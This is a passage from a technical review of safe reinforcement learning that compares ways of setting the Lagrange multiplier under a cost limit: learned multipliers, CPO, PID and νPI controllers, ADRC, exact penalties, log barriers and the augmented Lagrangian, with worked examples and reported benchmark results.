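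Experience in reinforcement learning is less encouraging. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024) write in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that primal-dual methods are still hard to get to perform well, mainly because they are sensitive to settings such as learning rates. Ji and colleagues call the approach a reliable baseline whose success depends heavily on its settings. A step size is easier to choose than a penalty weight, but it still has to suit the task.

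### Tuning the loop during training

Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the policy's learning rate as the multiplier changes. Their motivating example is a simulated car that has to drive fast within a cost limit of 10. A learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 when the multiplier was held at 1, but worse when it was held at 5. So no constant rate can suit a run in which the multiplier passes through both values.

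The reason is curvature, which grows with the weight on cost. From a bound on the error of each policy update, Chen and colleagues derive two rules for the learning rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{H_1}{\lambda + H_2} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \alpha = \frac{H_1'}{(\lambda + H_2')^2}.$$

Their constants are 0.001 and 3 for the first rule and 0.015 and 6 for the second. The learning rate therefore starts at 0.00033 under the first rule and 0.00042 under the second, and falls to about 0.00012 under both when the multiplier reaches 5. The derivation assumes that the Lagrangian has a single, bowl-shaped optimum in the policy's parameters. They accept that this is generally false in reinforcement learning, but suggest that it may hold near a local optimum.

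They compared the rules with four constant learning rates on four tasks, using PPO and a damped multiplier. Both rules beat every constant rate on two tasks and roughly matched the best one on the other two. The rules used the same constants on every task. To test robustness, they scaled the learning rates on the car task by eight factors from 0.2 to 4. Across the eight settings, the average return was 514 with a constant rate, 529 with the first rule and 531 with the second. The returns varied less than half as much under either rule as they did with a constant rate.

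The adaptive rates made the return less sensitive to tuning but did not improve compliance with the limit. The average cost exceeded 10 in three of the eight settings with a constant rate, in four with the first rule and in three with the second.

Metagradients are a more general way to tune settings while training runs, and *Meta SAC-Lag* (2024) applies them to SAC with a multiplier. The algorithm makes an ordinary policy update, scores the updated policy, and works out how the score would have changed under a slightly different setting. Suppose the setting is the weight itself. A policy step of size $\alpha$ moves the parameters by $\alpha(\nabla J - \lambda \nabla J_C)$, so raising $\lambda$ by a small amount shifts the result by $-\alpha \nabla J_C$ times that amount. The score $M$ therefore changes at the rate

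$$-\alpha\, \nabla M \cdot \nabla J_C.$$

The result then depends on how the designer defines the score $M$. If $M$ is return alone, and return and cost rise together, raising the weight lowers $M$, so the algorithm lowers the weight. If $M$ is return minus some multiple of cost, the designer has to choose that multiple, which is the same problem as choosing the weight. Metagradients can set a step size or a starting value, but the designer still has to build the cost limit into the score in some form.

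### Solving for the multiplier at every update

Another approach is to calculate the multiplier from scratch each time the policy changes. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) developed this method in *Constrained Policy Optimization* to keep every policy during training near the limit, which primal-dual methods don't guarantee.

Their algorithm, CPO, builds on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which allows each update to change the policy's action probabilities only by a set amount. CPO adds the cost limit to the same update:

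$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[A(s,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[A_C(s,a)]}{1-\gamma} \le d, \qquad D(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy, and $A$ and $A_C$ are the reward and cost advantages of its actions. The first constraint predicts the new policy's cost from episodes the current policy has already produced. The second keeps the distance $D$ between the two policies below $\delta$ so the prediction stays reasonably accurate.

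Each update is thus a small constrained problem with its own multiplier. If the policy is far below the limit, the multiplier is zero and the update maximizes only reward. At the limit, the multiplier is just large enough to stop the predicted cost from rising. The multiplier doesn't carry over to the next update, so the designer doesn't have to choose a starting value or step size for it, and violations don't have to build up before the penalty takes effect.

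Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's actions change the expected cost. The bound is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\delta = 0.01$, the values in Ji and colleagues' library, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If each unsafe step costs 1, the discounted cost can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.07. It also presupposes that the update problem has a solution, and a policy that starts far above the limit may have no way to get below it in one small step.

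The theorem covers the exact update, but training a neural network requires an approximate one. Ji and colleagues point out that CPO relies on Taylor approximations and on inverting a very large matrix, and that the resulting errors sometimes produce bad updates.

In 2019, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, tested CPO more broadly. It introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with safety costs, and compared CPO with PPO, TRPO and Lagrangian versions of both, which learn the multiplier. In *Safety Gym*, OpenAI's post announcing the results, the researchers called them preliminary and reported that the Lagrangian methods were "surprisingly better than CPO", which overturned an earlier finding. Achiam had led the work on CPO, so bias against it is unlikely to explain the result.

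Ji and colleagues later published results for OpenAI's code from that period, with a cost limit of 25. On four navigation tasks, CPO's cost was 2.0 to 3.7 times the limit, while the cost of PPO with a learned multiplier was 0.5 to 1.0 times the limit. CPO also had a higher return on all four tasks, as one would expect from a policy that exceeds the limit by so much.

Some of the gap may come from differences in implementation. In Ji and colleagues' own implementation, CPO's cost on the same tasks was only 1.1 to 1.75 times the limit. On PointGoal1 it was 1.1 times the limit, compared with 1.5 times for PPO with a learned multiplier. Ji and colleagues also found that, during training, the cost spent more time both far above and far below the limit with a learned multiplier than with CPO.

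## Why a learned weight oscillates, and how controllers damp it

A learned multiplier depends on every violation since training began, so it stays high for a while after the cost falls and low for a while after the cost rises. This makes the cost swing above and below the limit. Engineers who design thermostats and cruise controls have long dealt with the same oscillation, and most of the remedies come from control engineering.

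### A mass on a spring

So far, the agent in the running example has found the best $x$ before every multiplier update. Suppose instead that $x$ and $\lambda$ move together. The agent follows the gradient of its penalised objective, while the multiplier grows with the violation:

$$x' = -2(x-3) - \lambda, \qquad \lambda' = \alpha(x-1).$$

The primes are rates of change over time. Here $\alpha$ is the multiplier step size, measured relative to the policy's. (With a policy step size of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 updates.) Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

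$$x'' + 2x' + \alpha(x-1) = 0.$$

The same equation describes a mass on a spring moving through a thick liquid. The spring term, $\alpha(x-1)$, pulls $x$ towards the limit, and the drag term, $2x'$, slows it. The equation holds as long as $\lambda$ stays above zero.

Its solutions are built from terms $e^{st}$ with $s = -1 \pm \sqrt{1-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is at most 1, both values of $s$ are real and $x$ settles without swinging. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the square root is imaginary and $x$ swings around the limit. The table shows what happens when $x$ starts at 3 and $\lambda$ starts at 0.

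| $\alpha$ | Lowest $x$ | Time until $x$ stays within 0.1 of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | never below 1 | 22.9 |
| 1 | never below 1 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 2.7 |

For any step size $\alpha$ above 1, the swings shrink as $e^{-t}$. Raising $\alpha$ from 4 to 16 therefore makes the swings wider and more frequent, but they die out no sooner.

The drag of 2 comes from the curvature of the return. With a drag of $a$, oscillation starts at $\alpha = a^2/4$, so reducing the drag to 0.2 lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.01. In the earlier choice between actions A and B, return and cost are both linear, so there is no drag, which is why plain gradient steps kept circling the solution.

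Platt and Barr (1988) analyzed the general case in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, and Stooke and colleagues build on their work. With many parameters, the drag depends on the curvature of the objective plus $\lambda$ times the curvature of the constraint. Platt and Barr showed that if this drag resists motion in every direction, the parameters converge to a solution that satisfies the constraint. They also noted that the parameters tend to oscillate as they converge, with a frequency and settling time that depend on the multiplier step size. The condition is not guaranteed to hold for a neural network, because the curvature of its objective usually works against the drag in some directions.

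### A quarter of a cycle late

The multiplier is a running sum of violations, so it rises fastest when the cost is highest and keeps rising until the cost falls back to the limit. It therefore peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. At $\alpha = 4$, $x$ first reaches the limit at time 1.21, when the multiplier is 5.19, above the right weight of 4. The excess weight pushes $x$ down to 0.67, and the multiplier falls only while $x$ is below the limit.

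Stooke and colleagues found the same lag in a deep reinforcement-learning run that trained Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints, to press buttons under a cost limit of 200. The cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. Control engineers call a rule that sums past errors an integral controller, and this lag is a familiar sign that one is badly tuned.

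### The PID rule

The usual remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one. Stooke and colleagues applied it to the multiplier. After each batch of episodes, with an estimated cost $\hat J_C$, their algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the violation, $\Delta = \hat J_C - d$, which is negative when the cost is below the limit.
2. Update the running sum, $I \leftarrow \max(0,\ I + \Delta)$.
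3. Compute the rise in cost since an earlier measurement, $D = \max(0,\ \hat J_C - \hat J_{C,\text{prev}})$.
4. Set the multiplier, $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ K_P \Delta + K_I I + K_D D)$.
5. Update the policy with this $\lambda$.

The designer chooses the three gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$. When $K_P$ and $K_D$ are zero, the rule is the ordinary multiplier update with step size $K_I$.

In an example with a cost limit of 25, a sum $I$ of 50, and gains of $K_P = 0.1$, $K_I = 0.01$ and $K_D = 0.1$, the cost rises from 35 to 40. The sum becomes 65, so the integral term is 0.65. The proportional term is 1.5 and the derivative term is 0.5, which gives a multiplier of 2.65. If the next batch has a cost of 25, the proportional and derivative terms are zero and the multiplier drops immediately to 0.65. If the cost instead falls to 15, the integral term is 0.55 and the proportional term is −1. The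 total is negative, so the multiplier is set to zero and the agent trains on reward alone.

When the cost is steady at the limit, the proportional and derivative terms are zero, so only the integral term can keep the multiplier positive. A controller without it would settle with the cost still above the limit, as the squared penalty did.

### What each new term does to the swing

In the running example, a proportional gain $\beta$ changes the multiplier's equation to $\lambda' = \alpha(x-1) + \beta x'$. Substituting this as before gives

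$$x'' + (2+\beta)x' + \alpha(x-1) = 0.$$

The proportional term increases the drag coefficient from 2 to $2+\beta$ and does not change the spring constant. The weight stops oscillating once $(2+\beta)^2 \ge 4\alpha$, which means $\beta \ge 2\sqrt{\alpha} - 2$. A step size of $\alpha = 4$ requires a $\beta$ of at least 2, and a step size of 16 requires at least 6.

With $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 2$, $x$ falls smoothly from 3 towards 1 and stays within 0.1 of the limit after 1.5 units of time, compared with 2.6 without the proportional term. The multiplier equals 4 throughout. At the start the proportional term supplies all of it, and the integral term takes over as the violation shrinks. (That the sum is exactly 4 from the beginning is a coincidence of this starting point.)

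Too much proportional gain slows convergence. At $\alpha = 4$, the remaining violation eventually shrinks at a rate of 0.18 per unit of time when $\beta = 20$, compared with 2 when $\beta = 2$.

Stooke and colleagues show that, in a network with many parameters, the proportional term damps only the parameter changes that affect the cost. A squared penalty on the violation has a similar effect, which the next section covers.

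The proportional term does not remove the early violations needed to raise the multiplier from zero. At $\alpha = 4$, they must still add up to 1 after subtracting the amounts below the limit. The smooth run accumulates exactly 1 above the limit. The swinging run accumulates 1.36, so damping removes only the extra 0.36, which the swinging run offsets with over-conservative periods below the limit.

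While $x$ is rising, a derivative term with gain $\gamma$ divides its speed by $1+\gamma$. If the term also acted while the cost was falling, it would work like extra mass on the spring, and the example would start to oscillate at $\alpha = 1/(1+\gamma)$ instead of 1. Stooke and colleagues apply it only to increases in cost so that it doesn't slow decreases. They warn that derivative control may be prone to instability.

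Both terms react to the latest measurement, which is noisy when it comes from a few episodes. Stooke and colleagues therefore smooth them with moving averages that keep 95% of the old value for the proportional term and 90% for the derivative term. They also measure the rise in cost over 15 updates instead of one. The full controller thus adds two gains, two smoothing constants and a delay to tune. Stooke and colleagues also train separate value networks for reward and cost, because a single network that predicts $r - \lambda c$ would be out of date whenever $\lambda$ jumped.

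### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested the controller with PPO on four Safety Gym tasks. The cost limit was 25 for a simple point robot and 50 for a car. For Doggo, it was 200 when pressing buttons and 50 when walking to goals among hazards. They set the gains by hand, varying $K_I$ over several orders of magnitude at each of three proportional gains (0, 0.25 and 1), and averaged four runs per setting.

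With the ordinary multiplier, the cost oscillated or overshot and settled slowly in most of the environments tested. On the button task, with $K_I = 0.01$, a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. On the walking task, proportional control reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise for every $K_I$ above 0.0001, and the return stayed fairly high for every $K_I$ below 0.1.

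To compare settings, they added up the violations over all of training, without letting periods below the limit offset periods above it. On all four tasks, both proportional gains gave a lower total than the ordinary multiplier for $K_I$ below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and the gains made little difference. On the walking task, they also plotted final return against summed violations, and proportional control reached combinations of high return and low violation that no setting of the ordinary multiplier reached. The advantage held across a wide range of $K_I$ values, which is good evidence that the proportional term makes $K_I$ easier to choose.

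They tested the derivative term separately. On the button task, it removed the overshoot that remained with the ordinary multiplier and with proportional control, and it slowed the rise in cost towards the limit. For the point robot, they raised the limit from 10 to 35 partway through training, and the cost climbed to the new limit more gradually with derivative control. That could give a person monitoring a physical system more time to intervene.

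### A steady cost and a swinging multiplier

On the walking task, raising $K_I$ made the cost oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared. This result seems to contradict the warning in the software libraries that a large multiplier step size causes oscillation.

The difference comes from the multiplier's behavior. Stooke and colleagues compared three settings on Doggo's button task: $K_I = 0.001$ with and without proportional control, and $K_I = 0.1$ without it. With $K_I = 0.1$, the cost stayed steady, but the multiplier swung between its extremes over the first 500 updates. The agent therefore alternated between training almost entirely on reward and almost entirely on cost, and its long-term return was lower. With $K_I = 0.001$ and proportional control, the multiplier stayed fairly steady and the return was high.

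In the running example, the cost can look steady while the multiplier oscillates. The multiplier swings $\sqrt{\alpha}$ times as widely as the cost, which is twice as widely at $\alpha = 4$ and four times as widely at $\alpha = 16$. Dividing the objective by $1+\lambda$ also keeps each policy update small, so the cost probably doesn't move far in either direction when the multiplier reverses every few updates.

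The libraries' warning is therefore compatible with these runs if it refers to the multiplier. In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) studied multipliers directly by training a classifier to separate two kinds of iris with a fixed margin. Every data point in this task is a constraint, and the right multipliers are known. With ordinary updates, large step sizes made the oscillations worse. With small ones, the multipliers didn't diverge, but they never reached the right values. A designer who plots only the cost can miss this problem, so plotting $\lambda$ as well is useful.

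### Integral windup

The sum in the integral term can also grow far too large before the policy has time to respond. Control engineers call this windup. It is worst when the cost can rise much further above the limit than it can fall below it.

Peng and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the policy must be safe with a probability of 99.9%. While the policy is safe only half the time, each update adds its shortfall of 0.499 to the sum. Once the policy is always safe, it exceeds the requirement by only 0.001, and each update subtracts that amount. One of the early updates therefore takes 499 later ones to undo, and the agent remains over-conservative in the meantime.

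Their remedy, integral separation, leaves large violations out of the sum. In the car-following simulation, a shortfall above 0.2 added nothing, one between 0.05 and 0.2 counted at 30%, and a smaller one counted in full. While the shortfall is too large to add to the sum, the proportional term supplies the penalty. With their gain of 15, a shortfall of 0.5 gives a weight of 7.5. Integral separation adds three settings (the two thresholds and the reduced rate). It also adds a new way to fail, since the sum never starts to grow if the proportional term can't bring the shortfall below the upper threshold.

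Peng and colleagues tested separation from five deliberately unsafe starting policies. Without it, the policies quickly became 100% safe but then stayed too cautious and earned poor reward. Separation fixed this. In their main comparison, the full method met both the 90% and 99.9% requirements without periodic oscillation. The ordinary multiplier roughly met both but oscillated at 90%, and it earned less reward.

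At the 90% requirement, they also varied each gain over a sixteenfold range and the reduced rate from 0.1 to 0.5. The average probability of staying safe ranged from 88.2% to 91.6%, so several settings fell slightly short. The lowest average came from the largest proportional gain, 60, where the runs also varied most. They still used a proportional gain of 60 on a real wheeled robot that had to avoid a moving obstacle, with an integral gain of 0.02 instead of 0.6. The robot avoided the obstacle in all five test scenarios, even when the researchers steered the obstacle into its path. The method tolerates moderate errors in its gains, but a new task may need very different ones.

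Sohrabi and colleagues discuss a simpler fix, which resets the multiplier to zero as soon as the constraint is satisfied. This prevents windup when the constraint is measured exactly. With a noisy estimate, a single batch that appears to satisfy the constraint by chance would remove the entire penalty, so the method is a poor fit for most reinforcement learning.

A weighted average is another way to stop the sum from growing. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, report that an ordinary PID controller still left oscillations in their algorithm. They replaced the sum with

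$$I \leftarrow I + w(\Delta - I),$$

where $w$, the one new setting, is between 0 and 1. Old violations now fade, so the term can't wind up. But it also can't hold the multiplier up. When the cost is steady, $I$ equals the current violation, and the multiplier is $(K_P + K_I)\Delta$, which is zero at the limit. In the running example, gains that add up to 18 would leave the agent at $x = 1.2$, exactly where a squared penalty with a factor of 18 left it.

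Their pseudocode uses a different rule, where $I$ changes only when the violation is larger than $I$, so it never falls. This rule can keep a multiplier high, but an early peak stays in the term permanently. On two Safety Gym tasks, their algorithm had the highest return during training and few violations. It also estimates costs differently and picks the sampled action with the lowest predicted cost, so this comparison can't show how much the weighted term contributed.

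### Smoothing the proportional term

Sohrabi and colleagues propose a controller called νPI, which drops the derivative term and smooths the proportional one:

$$\xi_t = \nu\,\xi_{t-1} + (1-\nu)\Delta_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_0 + \kappa_p\,\xi_t + \kappa_i \sum_{\tau \le t} \Delta_\tau,$$

with $\lambda$ kept at or above zero. The new settings are the proportional gain $\kappa_p$ and the smoothing constant $\nu$, while $\kappa_i$ is the usual step size. Stooke and colleagues already smoothed their proportional term in practice. What Sohrabi and colleagues add is an analysis of the rule and a comparison with the optimisers that engineers normally use.

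Suppose $\nu = 0$, $\kappa_i = 1$, $\kappa_p = 3$, and the last violation was 10. If the next violation is 12, the ordinary rule raises the multiplier by 12 and νPI raises it by 18. After a violation of 8, νPI raises the multiplier by only 2. After a violation of 5, νPI lowers it by 10, although the policy is still over the limit. The penalty starts to fall before the cost reaches the limit, which prevents the overshoot.

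The analysis also explains why momentum, a standard way to speed up neural network training, is unhelpful here. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that two common forms are special cases of νPI. With positive momentum, the equivalent proportional gain is negative. For example, a step size of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9 correspond to $\kappa_p = -0.9$ in the most common form. A negative gain makes the multiplier rise faster while the violation shrinks and more slowly while it grows.

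In the iris task, only νPI reached the right multipliers. Ordinary updates, positive and negative momentum, and Adam all failed, even with the best settings found in a search. Ji and colleagues use Adam for the multiplier in their single-agent algorithms, so it is worth testing whether Adam also fails in reinforcement learning. On the iris task, νPI needed a $\kappa_p$ of at least 1, and larger values widened the range of step sizes that worked. In the running example, a larger $\beta$ likewise allows a larger $\alpha$ without making the weight oscillate.

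They also trained an image classifier that could keep at most 30% of the connections in each layer. With ordinary updates, every layer ended between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit, and test accuracy was 84.1%. With νPI, the layers ended between 1.7 points below and 0.1 above, and accuracy was 86.2%. Raising $\kappa_p$ reduced the overshoot steadily until the network no longer met the limit, so a designer can find a good value by bisection.

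A third experiment shows the effect of noise, which matters more for reinforcement learning. A classifier had to give positive predictions at equal rates across groups of people. Without smoothing, the proportional term amplified the noise and the multipliers became unstable. With $\nu = 0.99$ they were stable, and the classifier reached a training accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 89% for ordinary updates, with about the same violation. None of the three experiments used reinforcement learning, where the noise is usually worse, so $\nu$ would probably need to be chosen carefully there.

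Sohrabi and colleagues suggest fixing a fairly large $\kappa_p$, then trying values of $\kappa_i$ around a step size that works for the ordinary rule. They use $\nu = 0$ when the constraint can be measured exactly.

### Active disturbance rejection

A PID controller reacts to the cost without any estimate of what is driving it. Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) adds such an estimate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, apply it to the multiplier. They model the acceleration of the cost as

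$$J_C'' = f - \lambda,$$

where the disturbance $f$ stands for everything except the multiplier, including noise and the pull of the reward. A component called an observer compares the cost's actual movement with the movement the multiplier alone would produce, and attributes the difference to $f$. Its estimate $\hat f$ follows

$$\hat f' = \omega_o\,(f - \hat f),$$

so a larger observer gain $\omega_o$ makes it track changes faster. The controller adds $\hat f$ to the multiplier to cancel the disturbance.

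The second change is to steer the cost toward a moving reference $r$ instead of directly toward the limit. The reference starts at the current cost and approaches the limit smoothly, at a speed set by $c_r$. If the cost starts at 100 with no trend, the limit is 25 and $c_r$ is 0.1, the reference is at about 80 after 10 updates and 28 after 50. This avoids a sudden jump in the penalty at the start but allows some early violation of the limit.

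Put together, the multiplier is

$$\lambda = (k_{ap} + \omega_o k_{ad})(J_C - r) + (k_{ad} + \omega_o)(J_C' - r') + \omega_o k_{ap}\!\int (J_C - r)\,dt - r''.$$

The designer sets $k_{ap}$, $k_{ad}$ and $c_r$. During training, the algorithm estimates a safe lower bound for $\omega_o$ from how sharply the cost's acceleration changes as the cost changes.

The three brackets are a proportional, a derivative and an integral term, measured from the moving reference. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim that PID is a special case of ADRC, with the reference fixed at the limit and the gains matched. The algebra is correct, but matching the gains can require a negative one. For the PID controller in their own experiments, with gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01, the only solution has a $k_{ad}$ of about −0.08, whereas their stability analysis assumes that $k_{ap}$ and $k_{ad}$ are positive. Conversely,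 an ADRC controller with a constant $\omega_o$ and a fixed reference is a PID controller, so what ADRC adds is the moving reference and the automatic choice of $\omega_o$.

They also prove that ADRC estimates the disturbance more accurately than an integral term does and, with a large enough $\omega_o$, responds with less lag. The proof applies to the simplified model and assumes that $f$ changes at a limited rate. In the running example, the multiplier sets the speed of $x$, not its acceleration, so $f$ would have to include the multiplier's own movements, and the assumption may not hold when the multiplier moves quickly.

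The main experiments used PPO on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. The table shows the share of training episodes that exceeded the cost limit and the average cost during training.

| Task | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90%, 84 | 85%, 69 | 50%, 34 |
| CarCircle | 47%, 34 | 53%, 31 | 21%, 19 |
| RacecarGoal | 81%, 54 | 72%, 49 | 47%, 30 |
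| RacecarPush | 58%, 36 | 71%, 50 | 47%, 29 |

ADRC had the lowest figures on all four tasks, but its average cost still exceeded the limit on three of them. PID did worse than the ordinary multiplier on RacecarPush, and later benchmarks also report weak results for it.

The difference in results may be due more to the size of the gains than to the observer. The PID controller used the same small gains on every task, while ADRC set its own through $\omega_o$. With the default $k_{ap}$ of 0.1 and $k_{ad}$ of 0.01, even a modest estimate of 0.2 for the cost's sensitivity requires an $\omega_o$ of at least 10. At that value, the integral gain is 1, a hundred times that of the PID controller. A PID controller tuned for each task would have been a stronger baseline.

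Zhang and colleagues tested ADRC with each of the two additions removed in turn. On RacecarGoal with PPO, 33% of episodes exceeded the limit with full ADRC and 79% with PID. Removing one addition raised ADRC's share to 54% and removing the other raised it to 65%, so each addition seems to help on that task. Two tables in the paper disagree about which removal gave which figure.

They argue that ADRC makes hand-tuning unnecessary, but their own sensitivity tests only partly support this. On RacecarGoal, every tested setting beat PID. On CarPush, where a car pushes a box to a goal, raising $k_{ap}$ from 0.1 to 1 increased the share of episodes over the limit from 16% to 86%, worse than both PID and the ordinary multiplier. Values of $c_r$ from 0.05 to 0.25 gave shares of 45%, 16%, 57%, 12% and 34%. These figures show no trend, so much of the variation is probably chance.

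The share of episodes over the limit also favours over-conservative policies, since a policy whose expected cost equals the limit may exceed it in about half of its episodes. In Hopper, with TRPO as the learning algorithm, ADRC reduced this share from 39% to 1%, but its average cost was 12, less than half the limit, and its average return during training was 1,081, compared with 1,448 for PID. In Swimmer, however, ADRC with TRPO had a higher return than PID, 35.7 compared with 27.7, at a slightly lower cost.

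## Penalising the violation itself

A controller changes how quickly the multiplier responds to a violation. A designer can also include the violation in the agent's objective, as the squared penalty does, so that the penalty changes as soon as the policy's cost does.

Such penalties differ in their effective weight, the extra amount they subtract for one more unit of cost at the policy's current cost. The agent can settle at the limit only if the effective weight at the limit equals the slope of the return-cost frontier, which is 4 in the running example. A squared penalty has an effective weight of zero at the limit, so it always leaves some violation.

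### Exact penalties

An exact penalty is proportional to the violation instead of its square. The agent maximises

$$J(\pi) - K \max\bigl(0,\ J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

In the running example, the slope of this objective is $+4$ just below the limit and $4 - K$ just above it. With $K = 2$, both slopes are positive, so the agent moves past the limit and settles at $x = 2$, as it would with a fixed weight of 2. If $K$ is greater than 4, the slope just above the limit is negative and the best choice is exactly $x = 1$. This holds for both $K = 5$ and $K = 50$, so the designer only needs a factor that is high enough.

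In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) add this penalty to PPO and call the result P3O. They prove that the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if $K$ is at least the largest multiplier.

An exact penalty also works on two problems that defeat a fixed weight on cost. In the choice between actions A and B, no fixed weight singles out $p = 0.5$. With an exact penalty and $K = 2$, the objective rises until $p = 0.5$ and falls afterwards, so that policy is the only best one. (At $K = 1$, the multiplier itself, the tie remains, so in practice the factor should be strictly larger.)

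The other is the cosine problem with a limit of 0.5. The penalised objective is 0.87 at the wanted answer and $0.5K$ at $x = \pi/2$, so the wanted answer has the lower value once $K$ exceeds 1.73, which is three times the multiplier of 0.58. The theorem gives too low a threshold here because its proof assumes that the best policy also optimises the Lagrangian, which is false when there is a duality gap. A finite factor is still enough, though. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalties on violations from their criticism of fixed weights.

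The drawback is that the slope changes suddenly at the limit, from $+4$ to $-46$ when $K = 50$. Suppose the agent starts at $x = 3$ and takes gradient steps of size 0.05. It drops to 0.5, climbs to 1.18 in three steps, falls to −1.14, and needs seven more steps to get back above 1. It never settles, and this chattering covers a range of roughly the step size times $K$, here 2.5.

With $K = 5$ the range is only about 0.25, but the agent is above the limit most of the time. If the steps are small, the upward and downward moves have to cancel, so the agent is above the limit on a share $4/K$ of its steps, which is 80% for $K = 5$ and 8% for $K = 50$. In both cases the weight averages 4 over time, so the penalty reproduces the right multiplier by switching between 0 and $K$. Shrinking the steps during training removes the chatter but slows learning.

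P3O has a further reason to keep $K$ low. Each update predicts the new policy's cost from the old policy's episodes, and Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error grows in proportion to

$$K m \sqrt{\delta},$$

where $m$ is the number of constraints and $\delta$ measures how far the policy moves. Doubling $K$ doubles this bound unless the policy moves only a quarter as far. They acknowledge the resulting trade-off: $K$ has to exceed a multiplier that nobody knows, but a very large $K$ hurts performance.

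They suggest two ways to set $K$. The first raises it by a constant ratio at every gradient step, up to a maximum. The second rescales the reward and cost advantages to a standard range and uses one fixed $K$ for every task. They report stable training over a wide range of values. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) apply an exact penalty at every state and fix the factor at 5 because they can't estimate the largest multiplier.

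In P3O's tests, which used five seeds per algorithm, one task rewarded a four-legged robot for running in a circle under a cost limit of 50. P3O reached a return of 254 at a cost of 46, while PPO with a learned multiplier reached 190 at a cost of 28. PPO left almost half of the cost limit unused, which may explain much of the gap in return. The comparison is cleaner in a task of gathering apples while avoiding bombs, where the costs were 0.51 and 0.48 against a limit of 0.5. P3O's return was still 31% higher in that task.

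### Logarithmic barriers

A barrier penalises the agent for getting close to the limit from the safe side. Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO), which Liu, Ding and Liu published in 2020, adds this term to PPO's objective:

$$\frac{1}{t} \log\bigl(d - J_C(\pi)\bigr).$$

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. The setting $t$ controls how close the agent can get before the barrier outweighs the reward.

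In the running example, the barrier's effective weight is $1/(t(1-x))$. The agent settles slightly below the limit, where this weight equals the slope of the return.

| $t$ | Settles at | Unused allowance | Step size must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.775 | 0.225 | 0.092 |
| 10 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.0012 |

As with the squared penalty, getting ten times closer to the limit requires steps about ten times smaller. But here the remaining error is on the safe side of the limit, so the designer loses a little return instead of accepting a small violation.

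The barrier also needs a policy that already meets the limit, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. An agent that starts at $x = 3$ has no objective to improve. Zhang and colleagues point out that an initial policy often breaks the limit, so IPO needs a separate recovery phase first. They also warn of numerical problems as the penalty goes to infinity.

Noise can make a policy that starts out feasible appear to break the limit. The average cost of the earlier batch of 20 episodes had a standard error of about 9. With that much error, a policy with a true cost of 15 and a limit of 25 would appear to break the limit in about 13% of batches. The logarithm is undefined for those batches, so an implementation needs a rule for handling them, and that rule may matter as much as the barrier. In the benchmark in *CSPO*, IPO's final cost was above the limit on eight of nine tasks.

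### The augmented Lagrangian

A multiplier can supply the weight that a squared penalty lacks at the limit. The augmented Lagrangian combines a multiplier $\lambda$ with a squared penalty whose factor, $\rho$, can stay moderate. If $g = J_C(\pi) - d$, the agent maximises

$$J(\pi) - \frac{1}{2\rho}\Bigl(\max(0,\ \lambda + \rho g)^2 - \lambda^2\Bigr).$$

The effective weight is $\max(0,\ \lambda + \rho g)$. It equals $\lambda$ at the limit, rises above $\lambda$ during a violation and falls below it when the policy has room to spare. After training the policy, the classical method updates the multiplier with $\rho$ as the step size:

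$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \rho g).$$

Suppose $\rho = 2$ and $\lambda$ starts at 0 in the running example. The first round is an ordinary squared penalty with a factor of 2, so the agent settles at $x = 2$. The violation of 1 raises $\lambda$ to 2, and the agent then settles at $x = 1.5$. This raises $\lambda$ to 3, $x$ falls to 1.25, and $\lambda$ rises to 3.5. The violation halves every round and is below 0.02 by the seventh policy. The squared penalty alone needed a factor of 198 and step sizes below 0.01 to reach that level, whereas with $\rho = 2$ any step size below 0.5 works in every round.

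The squared term also makes large step sizes for the multiplier safer. Without it, a step size of 4 made the agent alternate forever between $x = 3$ and $x = -1$. With $\rho = 4$ and the same step size, each round cuts the violation to a third. When the step size equals $\rho$, each round multiplies the violation by $2/(2+\rho)$, so in this example the violation shrinks towards zero for every positive $\rho$, provided the agent can train the policy fully each round.

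The next table compares the effective weights near the limit. The agent needs a weight of 4 at $x = 1$, and the weight must change gradually on either side of that point for training to be smooth.

| Penalty | $x = 0.9$ | $x = 1$ | $x = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
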